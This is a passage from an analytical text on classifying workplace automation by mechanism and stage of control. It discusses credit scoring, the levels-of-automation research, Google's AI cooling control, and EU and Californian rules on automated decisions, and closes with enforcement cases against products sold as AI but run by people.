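The rules are less clear when the machine only supplies an input to a person's decision. The shop's score of 6% falls between the two thresholds, so a loan officer looks at it and decides. The emphasis on the final output favours workflow, because that output is an approval, but the machine only produces the score. The instructions allow a class for a machine that merely assists, and the phrase "through what mechanism" would favour inference or scoring here. If officers follow the score nearly every time, this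 approval also differs little from an automatic one.

### Testing whether AI is material

The Atlas has two more fields that record the role of learned models. The first, AI materiality, depends on the removal test already applied to photographed invoices. AI is not material if conventional technology could do much the same job without the learned component.

The chatbot that requests a tax return fails this test, because a standard email would do the same job. Document capture passes if the applications arrive only as scans in many layouts.

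Credit scoring is harder to classify. Suppose a neural network identifies 70 of every 100 borrowers who will default, while a scorecard written by the bank's staff identifies 60, with the same number of false alarms. The bank could automate the task with either, but it would lose more money with the scorecard. Garg and colleagues tell the model not to count AI as material merely because it improves an input to a task that would still be automated in much the same way. By that rule, AI is immaterial to the approval step. Whether it is immaterial to the score itself is less clear, because the bank mainly wants the score to be accurate and the instructions don't specify how much worse the alternative may be.

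The definition of AI also leaves some cases unresolved. It includes systems that learn patterns from data and excludes lookup tables, but a scorecard fits both descriptions if a statistician calculates its points from 50,000 past loans and prints them in a table.

The language model rated AI as material to 27.8% of all task-country pairs and 63.9% of the exposed ones. Among exposed tasks, the share is roughly 35% in the poorest countries and more than 70% in the richest. These figures depend on what each task could use instead of AI, so they could fall if, for example, more banks exchanged statements as structured data.

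When AI is material, the second field records what the learned model mainly does. There are four functions:

| AI function | What the learned model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State inference | Detects, labels, scores or forecasts something | Estimating the shop's probability of default |
| Content transformation | Extracts, summarises, translates or writes content | Reading scanned bank statements |
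| Recommendation and decision support | Ranks options or proposes a choice | Suggesting a loan of $20,000 instead of $30,000 |
| Adaptive control | Sets or adjusts the actions of a physical system | Steering a robot arm |

The AI's function can differ from the system's class. If the approval rule needs a neural network's score to work, approval is a rule-based workflow in which AI is material, and the AI's function is state inference. A robot with learned vision and conventional controls is classed as physical execution, and the AI's function is again state inference. If a learned model also steers the robot's arm, the language model has to choose the more central function. The default is adaptive control when learned control carries out most of the physical work.

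This field provides information that a yes-or-no label for AI does not. Garg and colleagues compared the American labels with the share of work-related ChatGPT messages that concerned each of 164 work activities in the spring of 2026. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite, was 0.41 for exposure through content transformation, 0.22 for exposure in which AI was material in any way, and −0.28 for state inference. A chatbot mostly produces text, so one would expect this pattern if the functions mean what their names suggest. The comparison covers one consumer product in one country.

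### Where does the task begin and end?

A more serious objection is that the procedure can classify the same bank software differently depending on where the analyst decides a task begins and ends. If "process a loan application" is one task, its output is a completed application and it probably counts as one rule-based workflow. If the analyst splits it into the six steps above, four are workflows, one is scoring and one is planning.

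Existing task lists vary in how much work a single task covers. O\*NET OnLine gives 30 tasks for loan officers, which range from computing payment schedules to analysing an applicant's finances, credit and property to decide whether a loan is feasible. One O\*NET task for loan clerks combines recording applications with recording payments, which come at opposite ends of the shop's loan. Before the classification, Garg and colleagues had each task statement shortened to a title of five to ten words. This may drop part of a compound task, though a separate field flags titles that remain too broad.

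One approach is to divide the work into finer tasks. This helps with the loan, because the credit score appears as a mechanism only after the split. But a long list of tasks can still contain broad ones. *Financial Services Task Inventory* divides the work of financial firms into 4,075 tasks, and its example of the most detailed level is "Originate Residential Mortgage Applications", which could include all six steps.

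Splitting can also go too far. A simple credit score is produced by fetching the shop's figures, multiplying each by a weight and adding up the results. Each of these three operations is a predefined informational step, so listing them separately would give three workflows and no scoring. The score also disappears from the classification if the tasks are too broad. A sensible place to stop is an output that somebody would accept or pay for by itself. A bank might buy a credit score from another firm, but it would have no use for one multiplied figure.

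Firms can also change where one task ends and the next begins. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a fixed sequence of steps that a firm can group into tasks. AI can carry out several consecutive steps as a "chain", and a worker checks only the last output. Because the earlier steps need no separate checks, it can be worthwhile to give AI a step that a person does better.

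A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a clerk can read the shop's documents in 4 minutes. An AI system reads them correctly 95% of the time and writes a correct credit summary 90% of the time. Checking either output takes the clerk 5 minutes, and after an error the system tries again without using any of the clerk's time. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the clerk needs 1/*p* checks on average.

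Taken alone, reading is a job for the clerk, at 4 minutes by hand and 5/0.95, or about 5.3, with AI. The answer changes if AI is going to write the summary anyway. Reading by hand and then checking the AI's summary takes

4 + 5/0.90 ≈ 9.6 minutes,

while giving both steps to AI and checking only the summary takes

5/(0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 5.8 minutes.

In the first arrangement, the clerk delivers a set of figures for the next step to use. In the second, nobody looks at the figures, and the summary is the only output. Document capture is now a step in producing the summary rather than a separate task, so a classifier that follows the boundary rules would no longer give it its own class.

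Demirer and colleagues find signs that firms do group steps in this way. They combined records of the tasks people give to the AI model Claude with data on the order of steps in business processes. They took this order from practitioners' documentation and, for O\*NET occupations, generated it with a language model. AI carried out consecutive steps far more often than expected by chance. Similar steps were also more likely to be done by AI in workflows where AI did the neighbouring steps. These are correlations from an early stage of adoption, but they suggest that a fixed list of tasks will describe firms less well as chains get longer.

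Dividing work into finer tasks therefore answers only part of the objection. It can reveal a mechanism that a broad task hides, but it can't account for a firm merging its steps. Demirer and colleagues also begin with a list of steps that somebody else has defined, so their model explains how a firm groups steps but not how finely an analyst should divide them.

The Atlas applies the same 18,797 tasks to every country, so a difference between Kenya and Germany can't come from dividing the work differently in the two countries. But another reasonable list of tasks would give different overall shares for the five classes.

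### What a single label leaves out

Suppose one bank approves every loan that is less than a fifth of the applicant's income, while another approves loans by applying a threshold to a neural network's score. Both approvals are rule-based workflows, so a regulator worried about errors in credit models can't use the class to tell the banks apart.

The AI fields do distinguish the two approvals. The second bank's approval is marked as using AI for state inference if the network passes the removal test, and the first bank's is not. But the fields cover only learned models. If the second bank used a scorecard written by its staff, both approvals would again have identical labels, although only one of them depends on an uncertain estimate. The model must also choose exactly one AI function, so if a bank needs one learned model to read its documents and another to produce its scores, the record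 omits one of those functions.

Another remedy is to measure several technologies separately. *Exposure to Digital Automation and Jobs in Global Value Chains* (2026) does this for families of digital automation technology and finds that job growth is associated with exposure to only some of them. A single measure for all the families could have hidden that result. The finding supports measuring technologies separately, but these families are not mechanisms in the Atlas's sense, so it does not show that the five mechanisms would differ in the same way.

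A rule that recorded every mechanism would need a limit. In the loan example, payout depends on approval, which depends on the score, which depends on document capture. If every contributing mechanism counted, payout would get nearly all the labels of the earlier steps, and most tasks in a modern bank would look alike. Counting only the mechanisms inside the task solves this, but it again requires deciding where the task ends. The shares would also no longer add up to 100%, because a task could have several labels.

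Keeping one main class and adding a list of important inputs would avoid most of these problems. The Atlas already uses a similar design for the labour margin. The language model first records whether there is a credible way to replace workers and whether there is one to assist them, then chooses the predominant one. For mechanisms, it could record approval as a rule-based workflow that uses scoring, whether or not the score comes from a learned model.

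### Judging what employers buy

The tie-break requires a judgement about the employer's purpose, which varies between employers. A small lender may buy credit scores for its staff to use in deciding on loans, while a large one may buy a system that approves or declines loans without showing anyone a score. The instructions specify typical settings in the named country, but the language model's input is only a short task title and the country's name, with no purchase records or contracts to show what employers there usually buy.

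Sometimes the task title is enough to decide which mechanism counts, because it names the output. For example, the credit analyst's task is to analyse data "to determine the degree of risk". The loan officers' task "Review and update credit and loan files" leaves the output unclear. It is a workflow if the bank wants an accurate record, but information transformation if the bank wants a fresh summary of each borrower.

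Garg and colleagues limit the tie-break's effect by using it only when two classes still seem possible after the checklist and the boundary rules. Classifying systems by their most advanced component would be easier, but it would move ordinary workflows into other classes whenever a firm added a learned model. Some disagreement remains, as a second language model given the same instructions chose the same class for 61.8% of tasks. This disagreement doesn't necessarily all come from the tie-break, because the two models could also have disagreed about the task core or whether any mechanism applied.

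For a particular firm, an analyst can replace much of this judgement with evidence about what the buyer would reject. The bank is buying a workflow if it would reject a document reader for leaving the loan form incomplete, and content if it would reject the reader for omitting a large debt from a summary. Contracts and acceptance tests often contain this information, though collecting them for 18,797 tasks in 124 countries would be a very different project from the Atlas.

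## What does the stage of control add?

The stage of control is the point at which the machine acts in the sequence of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. It distinguishes systems that have the same mechanism but leave different work to people. For example, two programs may both belong under planning and control because they choose an allocation under constraints, but one proposes a delivery plan that the dispatcher is free to ignore, while the other sends the same plan straight to the drivers' phones.

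### Four stages and ten levels

The idea comes from engineering psychology, the study of how people work with equipment such as cockpits and control rooms. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and to what extent. Their model has four stages, which for the kettle shop's invoice look like this:

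- In information acquisition, the machine gathers or filters information. The software fetches the invoice, the order and the delivery note.
- In information analysis, it works out what the information means. The software finds that the supplier billed for 220 kettles when the shop had ordered 200.
- In decision selection, it chooses what to do. The software could pay, hold the invoice or request a credit.
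- In action implementation, it carries out the choice. The software sends the money.

A machine can do a lot at one stage and nothing at another. For example, software might analyse every invoice but leave each decision to a clerk, or a clerk might spot a discrepancy unaided and let the software choose the remedy. The model therefore allows a separate level of automation for each stage.

The best-known scale of levels is older. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew it up in 1978, with ten steps from a person who does everything to a machine that ignores the person. Applied to the invoice for 220 kettles, it runs as follows:

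| Level | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the clerk handles the invoice alone |
| 2 | Lists everything the clerk could do |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few options |
| 4 | Suggests one option, such as paying for 200 kettles |
| 5 | Pays for 200 if the clerk approves |
| 6 | Pays for 200 unless the clerk objects within an hour |
| 7 | Pays for 200, then informs the clerk |
| 8 | Pays for 200 and informs the clerk only if asked |
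| 9 | Pays for 200 and informs the clerk only if the software's own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and pays without regard to the clerk |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a good deal in an office. If the clerk is at lunch, nothing happens at level 5, but at level 6 the money leaves the account. The scale also combines several things. Levels 2 to 4 are about who chooses, levels 5 and 6 about who must act for the payment to go ahead or to stop, and levels 7 to 9 about what the clerk learns afterwards.

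### Crossing the stages with the mechanisms

The four stages and the five mechanisms come from different fields and may not fit together. The table gives an example of each combination for which there is a plausible one.

| Mechanism | Acquisition | Analysis | Selection | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical execution | An arm takes a water sample from a tank | – | – | An arm welds a seam |
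| Rule-based workflow | Software downloads new invoices | Software compares invoice and order | A rule holds the invoice | Software sends the payment |
| Information transformation | A program transcribes a customer's call | A program summarises 200 complaints | A program drafts three replies for a clerk to choose from | A program writes a reply and sends it |
| Planning and control | A program chooses which machine an inspection drone visits next | – | A program assigns drivers to deliveries | A program changes a furnace's temperature setting |
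| Inference or scoring | A detector picks out the camera images with a person in them | A model estimates the chance that a kettle will leak | A model labels each insurance claim "pay" or "investigate" | – |

Four of the twenty cells are empty because moving an object involves no analysis or choice between options, a plan is already a choice, and a score does not carry out an action. The claim label is also a doubtful entry, because if software pays every claim labelled "pay", the task becomes a rule-based workflow, like the bank's automatic loan approvals.

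An analyst can partly predict the stage from the mechanism. In scoring tasks, for example, the machine usually works at the analysis stage. Knowing the stage adds the most for rule-based workflow and information transformation, which occur at all four stages, and for planning and control, where the machine may either propose a setting or apply it.

"Control" has two meanings here. The stage of control describes where any machine acts, including a payroll program or a welding robot. The class "planning and control" describes one kind of output, a plan or setting. A route planner belongs to that class even if the dispatcher uses none of its routes. A payroll program that transfers wages acts at the last stage of control but doesn't belong to the class.

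Classifying automation by mechanism leaves out discretion. Garg and colleagues do not record the stage of control, although they cite early work on industrial automation as showing that automation reallocates "tasks, discretion, and control" within production.

### Google's data-centre cooling

In Google's data centres, the stage of control changed while the mechanism stayed the same. Pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove the heat that the computers produce. The best settings depend on the weather, the load and how the machines affect one another, so fixed rules cannot cover every situation.

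In 2016, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed a system that recommended settings to the operators. The researchers trained a group of neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. The networks predicted future power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = energy used by the whole building / energy used by the computers

Two more groups of networks predicted the temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended action would stay within the operating limits. In a test on a live data centre, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40% and the PUE overhead, which is the part of PUE above 1, by 15%. If the computers draw 10 megawatts and the whole building draws 11.2, the PUE is 1.12. A 15% cut in the overhead saves 0.18 megawatts and brings the PUE down to about 1.10.

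The operators had to vet each recommendation and carry it out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that they learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the load over more equipment, but found that following its advice took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether they could get the savings without the manual work.

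The later system sets the controls directly. Every five minutes it reads the sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and picks the combination that minimises it within safety constraints. It sends the chosen settings to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own constraints and applies them. This happens 288 times a day, so an operator who spent two minutes vetting each round would need more than nine and a half hours.

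Both systems are classified as planning and control because each outputs a setting. On the ten-level scale, however, the first is at about level 4 and the second at about level 7. The operators' work accordingly changed from judging and applying settings to defining the boundaries, watching the system and switching it off if necessary.

Automatic checks also replaced the operator's approval as the safeguard against mistakes. In 2016, a bad recommendation did harm only if an operator accepted it. The 2018 system discards low-confidence actions and compares the rest with a list of constraints that the operators wrote, before the local check is applied. These checks should stop a dangerous setting, but a wasteful one within the limits could pass them all, where an experienced operator might have questioned it.

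Gamble and Gao report that the savings grew from 12% at launch to around 30% over nine months. The 30% figure isn't comparable with the 40% from 2016, because it is an average over several data centres, measured in energy per unit of cooling, and the engineers had deliberately confined the system to a narrower operating range. The difference between them therefore doesn't show whether taking the operators out of each decision helped or hurt.

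The Atlas would record some of this change in its AI function field, which would presumably read "recommendation and decision support" for the first system and "adaptive control" for the second. But that field covers only learned models, so it would be blank if Google's engineers had used ordinary optimisation in both years.

### What happens when the machine starts choosing

Researchers can test whether it matters that a person makes the choice by giving people more or less automation and then making it fail. A 2014 meta-analysis, led from the Technical University of Berlin and co-written by Wickens, combined 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. A system was counted as more automated if it acted at a later stage, at a higher level within a stage, or at more stages. The tasks came from fields such as aviation and process control.

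The experiments had measured different things in different units, so the researchers converted everything to ranks. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

This is the version without ties. Suppose an experiment compares three systems. If the more automated one does better in all three pairs, τ is 1. If it does better in two pairs and worse in one, τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33, and if it always does worse, τ is −1. The averages were:

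| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | 0.51 |
| Main task, after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Second task, automation working | 8 | 0.29 |
| Second task, after a breakdown | 3 | 0 |
| Workload as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means knowing what state the system is in. Some experiments measured it by asking questions, and others by counting errors, such as following wrong advice without noticing it was wrong.

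More automation was associated with better results when everything worked and worse results when people had to take over. The average result for workload is less solid than it looks, because six experiments found that workload fell with more automation, four found no relation and two found a strong increase.

In six experiments where the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions, τ was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, so both the benefit and the harm were larger. The proposed explanation is that choosing an action keeps a person familiar with the situation, much as people remember an answer better if they produced it themselves. Where a failed takeover would be serious, the researchers recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

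The −0.90 figure deserves less confidence than it usually gets. Only two of the six experiments have a value for the main task after a breakdown, and −0.90 is roughly the average of those two values, −0.82 and −1. The researchers also found the pattern by searching the results afterwards for something that might explain the differences. Ranks show the direction of an effect but not its size, since any statistically significant difference counts the same. Most of the experiments used students, who had much less practice than a control-room operator would have.

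Even a reliable trade-off would not show that people should always make the choice themselves. Suppose letting software choose the cooling settings saves $100 a day, but operators need an extra hour to recover after a breakdown, at a cost of $20,000. The software is worth having if it breaks down less often than once every 200 days. At Google, the rules and heuristics already on site take over the cooling when AI control ends, so operators don't have to turn valves by hand after a breakdown. The experiments tested a harsher case, in which people took over the whole task.

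### The dispute over levels

David Kaber, who co-authored four of the 18 experiments, later criticised the approach. Jamieson and Skraaning summarise his criticism in a published response and agree with much of it. By their summary, Kaber argues that models built on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, so the predictions may not match what happens in real workplaces. He also argues that how well people work with automation probably depends on more than information processing. He therefore wanted researchers to study the problems that designers face instead of constrained, artificial situations.

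Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying the model in some places and elaborating it in others can address some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. A simpler model, such as one that distinguishes only between analysing and choosing, is easier for a designer to apply, but it doesn't address the complaint that students in a laboratory are poor stand-ins for a crew that has run the same plant for years.

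Advocates of human-centred design object to the single scale itself. A scale from 1 to 10 implies that a machine can gain control only if a person loses it, but they argue that good design can give both people and machines more control. The cooling system partly supports their argument. It is highly automated, and operators no longer control each setting because the machine chooses the settings 288 times a day. But they still write the constraints and can leave AI control whenever they like. A single number can't express this division of control, although a separate level for each stage, with a note of who sets the limits, comes closer.

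Newer research on cars gives little support to any simple law about workload. With partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, did a meta-analysis because earlier findings were mixed. In some studies partial automation left drivers with a poor level of mental workload, and in others their workload was similar to that in manual driving.

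It still seems worth distinguishing analysing from choosing, because the difference determines who has to notice a mistake before it takes effect. The ten steps are more useful for describing automation than for measuring it, and the same caution applies to the autonomy levels that people now propose for AI agents.

### When does a score decide?

Of the four stages, a credit score belongs to analysis and the lender's decision belongs to selection. In practice, the score can also determine the decision, as when a loan officer refuses everyone with a low score.

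How often people's decisions match a score can be a misleading measure of how much they defer to it. Suppose an outside agency gives 200 of a bank's applicants a low score, and the loan officers refuse 190 of them. The officers' decisions match the score in 95% of these cases, but the officers also see each applicant's income and debts, and they might have refused most of these people without the score.

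The bank could find out by hiding the score from its officers for a random half of the files. Say the officers refuse 95 of the 100 low-scoring applicants whose scores they see. If they also refuse 90 of the 100 whose scores they don't see, the score changed about 5 decisions in 100, and the officers were mostly reaching the same conclusion by themselves. If they refuse only 40 without the score, it changed about 55, even though they agreed with the scores they saw equally often in both cases.

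A score can also decide cases by determining which ones a person reads. If a retailer receives 400 applications for a warehouse job, a manager who spends six minutes on each would need 40 hours to read them all. If software ranks the applicants and the manager reads only the top 20, the reading takes two hours. The manager may think hard about those 20 and completely reorder them, but nobody makes a decision about the other 380 after the software ranks them.

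A product's stage can therefore vary with how people use it. The same ranking software works at the analysis stage for a manager who reads every application and at the selection stage for one who reads only 20. A seller can truthfully call it decision support in both cases.

### Three legal tests

Lawmakers and courts also have to decide how much human involvement takes a decision outside the rules on automated decisions, because those rules would be easy to avoid if adding a person at the end were enough. European data protection law, the EU's AI Act and California's privacy rules set different thresholds.

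Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerned a woman whose loan application was refused after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights. It argued that its customers made the decisions.

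The Court considered three conditions. First, there must be a decision, and the Court held that the word is broad enough to include a calculated probability that somebody will repay. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, which the scoring did. Third, it must significantly affect the person, and for this the Court relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases". Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

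Under SCHUFA's position, the score would have been only a preparatory act. The Court rejected that position because it would leave a gap in protection. The agency would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores. Since such scoring now counts as a decision, it is prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

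By implication, a score is only support if the lender does not draw strongly on it. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the result depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The finding quoted above is a rate of agreement, which cannot by itself distinguish a bank that follows the score from one that reaches the same answer independently. The German court went further and said that the score normally determines whether and how the lender will contract with the person. But an agency with a hundred customers may be making automated decisions for some of them and not for others.

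**Article 6(3) of the AI Act.** The AI Act places special duties on "high-risk" systems, including those for certain listed uses in fields such as recruitment and credit. Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it only

- performs a narrow procedural task,
- improves the result of something a person has already done,
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it, or
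- prepares for an assessment.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret these conditions narrowly. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for is a narrow procedural task, but attaching a score or ranking to the data is not, because it is likely to affect the later assessment more broadly. A system that profiles people, by evaluating personal aspects such as their work performance, never qualifies for the exemption. Requiring a person to take part does not by itself exempt a system.

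Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a legal commentary, collects the examples for employment. Software that extracts data from CVs or schedules interviews can be exempt, although its provider must document the reasoning and register the system. Software that scores applicants' answers is high-risk. The exempt examples look much like information transformation, rule-based workflow or simple planning, while the scoring example is inference. The high-risk test therefore follows the mechanism more closely than the stage of control.

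The Commission differs from the Atlas on combined systems. In the Atlas, an upstream component cannot change the class of the final output, whereas under the Commission's draft guidelines a component can lose its exemption because of what lies downstream. If a CV reader feeds a program that ranks applicants, the Commission would judge the two as one high-risk system.

These guidelines are a draft from May 2026. The companion chapter on general principles, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), notes that they are not binding. Only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The high-risk rules for the listed uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

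Under California's rules, businesses that use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions must meet new requirements from 1 January 2027 (California Privacy Protection Agency, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, 2025). The definition covers technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decision-making or substantially replace it, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement (quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker, 2025).

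Human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. When such a person is involved, the output only supports the decision, however much weight it carries.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's earlier, stricter *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, meaning that a person uses its output as a key factor. By dropping this provision, the agency excluded cases in which a competent person relies heavily on a score but still reviews it.

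California's rule covers a broad range of technology, whereas the AI Act applies only to systems that infer how to generate their outputs, so it may not cover a scorecard of fixed points. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) gave the example of an ordinary spreadsheet. A business replaces human decision-making if it uses the spreadsheet to find what its best managers have in common and then promotes the junior employees who share those traits, but not if a manager uses it only to collect the marks that people have given.

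The retailer with 400 applicants shows how the tests differ. Suppose an outside company supplies the software, and the retailer hires in both Europe and California.

| Arrangement | SCHUFA judgment | AI Act, draft guidelines | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software puts CVs into a standard form and the manager reads them all | Support | Can be exempt | Support |
| Software also scores applicants; the manager reads every form, understands the score and often overrules it | Probably support | High-risk | Support |
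| The manager reads only the 20 applicants with the highest scores | Probably a decision for the other 380 | High-risk | Probably covered for the other 380 |

These are interpretations of the rules, and no court has ruled on such a case, but the middle row shows where the tests differ. The AI Act gives the same answer for a careful manager and a careless one, because the provider must classify the system before putting it on the market, when there is no manager to observe. The other two tests depend on how people use the output. That is fairer to the careful manager, but it requires evidence that a regulator may find hard to get. A signature on each file would not be enough, since people can sign a file without reviewing it. Hiding some of the scores at random would show how much they change the decisions.

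Whether software is high-risk under the AI Act also depends on the information it uses, which neither the mechanism nor the stage identifies. According to Data Protection Report, software that allocates work by neutral facts such as availability or location is not high-risk, but software that allocates delivery slots by measures of a worker's reliability is. A program that assigns deliveries to Ana, Ben and Carl by travel time would therefore not be high-risk, but it would be if it used their reliability records instead, even with the same mechanism at the same stage.

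## Why not classify by product name or by sector?

Most statistics on automation are sorted by product or by sector. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, counts the robots that manufacturers sell. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, asks firms which technologies they use and publishes the answers by industry. Comparable counts by mechanism are hard to find, so an economist who classifies by mechanism gives up a lot of data and needs a good reason to do so.

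### The many meanings of "robot"

Sostero takes the definition of a robot from the 2012 edition of ISO 8373, an international standard. A robot is an "actuated mechanism programmable in two or more axes with a degree of autonomy" that moves within its environment to perform intended tasks. Autonomy here means acting on what the machine senses, without human intervention. The definition excludes all software. It also leaves out self-checkout tills, which have no moving parts, and 3D printers, which follow their instructions without feedback from their surroundings.

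Vendors use the word "robot" more loosely. The da Vinci system is probably the best-known surgical robot, but a surgeon directs its movements, and Sostero does not consider it autonomous in any meaningful sense. Vendors also sell "software robots" that match invoices, "chatbots" that answer customers and "robo-advisors" that suggest investments, none of which has a body. A count of everything sold as a robot would therefore group the kettle shop's invoice program with a welding arm and a surgeon's instrument.

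Even the official standard separates industrial robots from service robots mainly by where people use them, rather than by how they work. A jointed arm is an industrial robot on a production line, but the same arm would be a service robot if it served food in a restaurant.

The machines called robots have changed too. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso, 2026) uses patent codes, keywords and text mining to separate traditional robots from robots with built-in AI in patents from 1980 to 2019. Patenting of AI-enhanced robots accelerated sharply from the early 2010s, while patenting of traditional robots followed a more gradual path. An economist who sees aggregate robot numbers double can't tell whether firms bought more traditional robots or AI-enhanced ones. The Atlas would put both kinds under the same mechanism, physical execution, but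 would record the difference under AI materiality.

### What service robots were doing in 2018

The evidence Sostero collected on actual use is from 2018, so it describes an earlier market. In that year, about 2% of EU firms with at least ten employees reported using service robots, and 5% industrial robots. Among the firms with service robots, 44% used them for warehouse management, 22% to transport people or goods, 21% for cleaning or waste disposal, 21% for assembly and 15% for surveillance, security or inspection. Only 9% used them as store clerks. Firms could choose several answers.

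Sostero concludes that firms mostly used these robots for dirty, strenuous or repetitive work, and that few robots looked like people or dealt with customers. Some that did were disappointing. The Henn na Hotel in Japan, which had used nearly 250 robots since 2015, got rid of half of them in 2019 because they needed human help to do their work adequately.

The name "service robot" covers machines with different mechanisms, although all of them move. Manufacturers sold 271,000 professional service robots worldwide in 2018. About 110,000 were for logistics, and these belong to physical execution. About 106,000, or 39% of the total, were for inspection and maintenance, a single sales category in which the mechanism depends on the job. A machine that scrapes rust from the inside of a pipe belongs to physical execution, while one that films the pipe and reports the cracks belongs to inference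 or scoring, because the owner wants the report.

### How a survey mixes tools and functions

Eurostat's 2018 questionnaire defined a service robot as a machine with a degree of autonomy that can operate in a complex and dynamic environment, "excluding its use in industrial automation applications". It also excluded "software robots (computer programs) and 3D printers". The kettle shop would therefore have had to report using no robots, even if the vendor called its invoice program a robot.

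Firms that used service robots then chose from a list of applications. "Cleaning or waste disposal tasks" describes a function. "Warehouse management systems" describes a kind of system. In the trade, that term usually means software that tracks stock, but Eurostat's examples were stacking pallets and handling goods. "Robotic store clerk tasks" describes a job, and "Assembly works performed by service robots" describes typical factory work, which the definition had apparently just excluded.

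The answers reflect this mixture. Vehicle makers had the highest rate of service-robot use of any broad industry group, at 7%, compared with 4% in retail. Of the vehicle makers with service robots, 59% used them for assembly. Sostero suspects that some firms confused the two kinds of robot, and that some "robotic store clerks" may have been self-service kiosks. Eurostat added longer definitions and more examples in 2020, which should have helped, but it kept the same list of applications.

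For one of their tests, Garg and colleagues use Eurostat survey data on the share of firms with at least ten employees that report using any AI technology. This measure tracks the spread of AI, but it can't show how firms automate their work. It would count both a publisher that translates books with a language model and a factory that detects leaking kettles with a neural network, though their mechanisms differ. A firm whose payroll runs entirely on fixed rules would be left out.

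### Products sold as AI but run by people

A product's name can also be misleading about whether a machine does the work. US authorities brought two such cases in 2025, one against a company that took orders at drive-through restaurants and one against the founder of a shopping app.

The first is the subject of *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. Presto agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings. According to The D&O Diary, a legal blog, it paid no civil penalty.

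Presto sold more than one system under the name Presto Voice. Until September 2022, every unit in commercial use ran on another company's speech technology. The SEC found that Presto had not adequately disclosed this. Presto then began to install units that ran on its own technology, and claimed in five registration statements that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking. The SEC found that the first version of this technology needed a person "in all instances". Software turned the customer's speech into text, agents in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered the order, and software read a confirmation back to the customer. In a more advanced version that Presto began to test in June 2023, people still entered about 70% of the orders.

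Presto also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%. The SEC found these rates misleading because Presto counted only interventions by restaurant staff. If staff stepped in on 4 of 100 orders, the rate would be 96%, even if agents abroad had typed in all 100.

In Presto's first version, the machine transcribed speech, but the restaurant needed an order in its till, and a person entered it. If we counted restaurants with Presto Voice, we would record order taking as automated, even though much of the work had moved to another country.

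The second case has not reached a verdict. In April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced an indictment of Albert Saniger, founder of Nate, whose app offered to complete purchases on any shopping site with a single tap (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). Prosecutors allege that Saniger told investors the app did this with AI, apart from some "edge cases", while knowing that its true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre allegedly made the purchases by hand. Prosecutors also allege that Saniger had engineers build bots for some transactions in late 2021, after repeatedly saying that Nate did not use them.

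The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) summarises a parallel civil complaint, which alleges that Nate relied "in large part" on contract employees and that Saniger raised over $42 million through misleading statements. Saniger has pleaded not guilty in the criminal case. *The First Real Test* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that both cases were still at an early stage in June 2026 and describes the matter as the first of its kind to head towards trial instead of a settlement.

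If the allegations are true, one product name covered at least two ways of producing the same output. People completed purchases by hand, and simple bots later completed some of them. The bots were presumably closer to a rule-based workflow than to the learned system that investors had heard about.

These cases don't show how common the practice is, because regulators pursue companies they suspect of misleading somebody. Classifying by mechanism would not have automatically exposed Presto, because the Atlas's language model never examines a product. But an analyst who studies a particular firm has to find out what produced the output, and may find that a person did.

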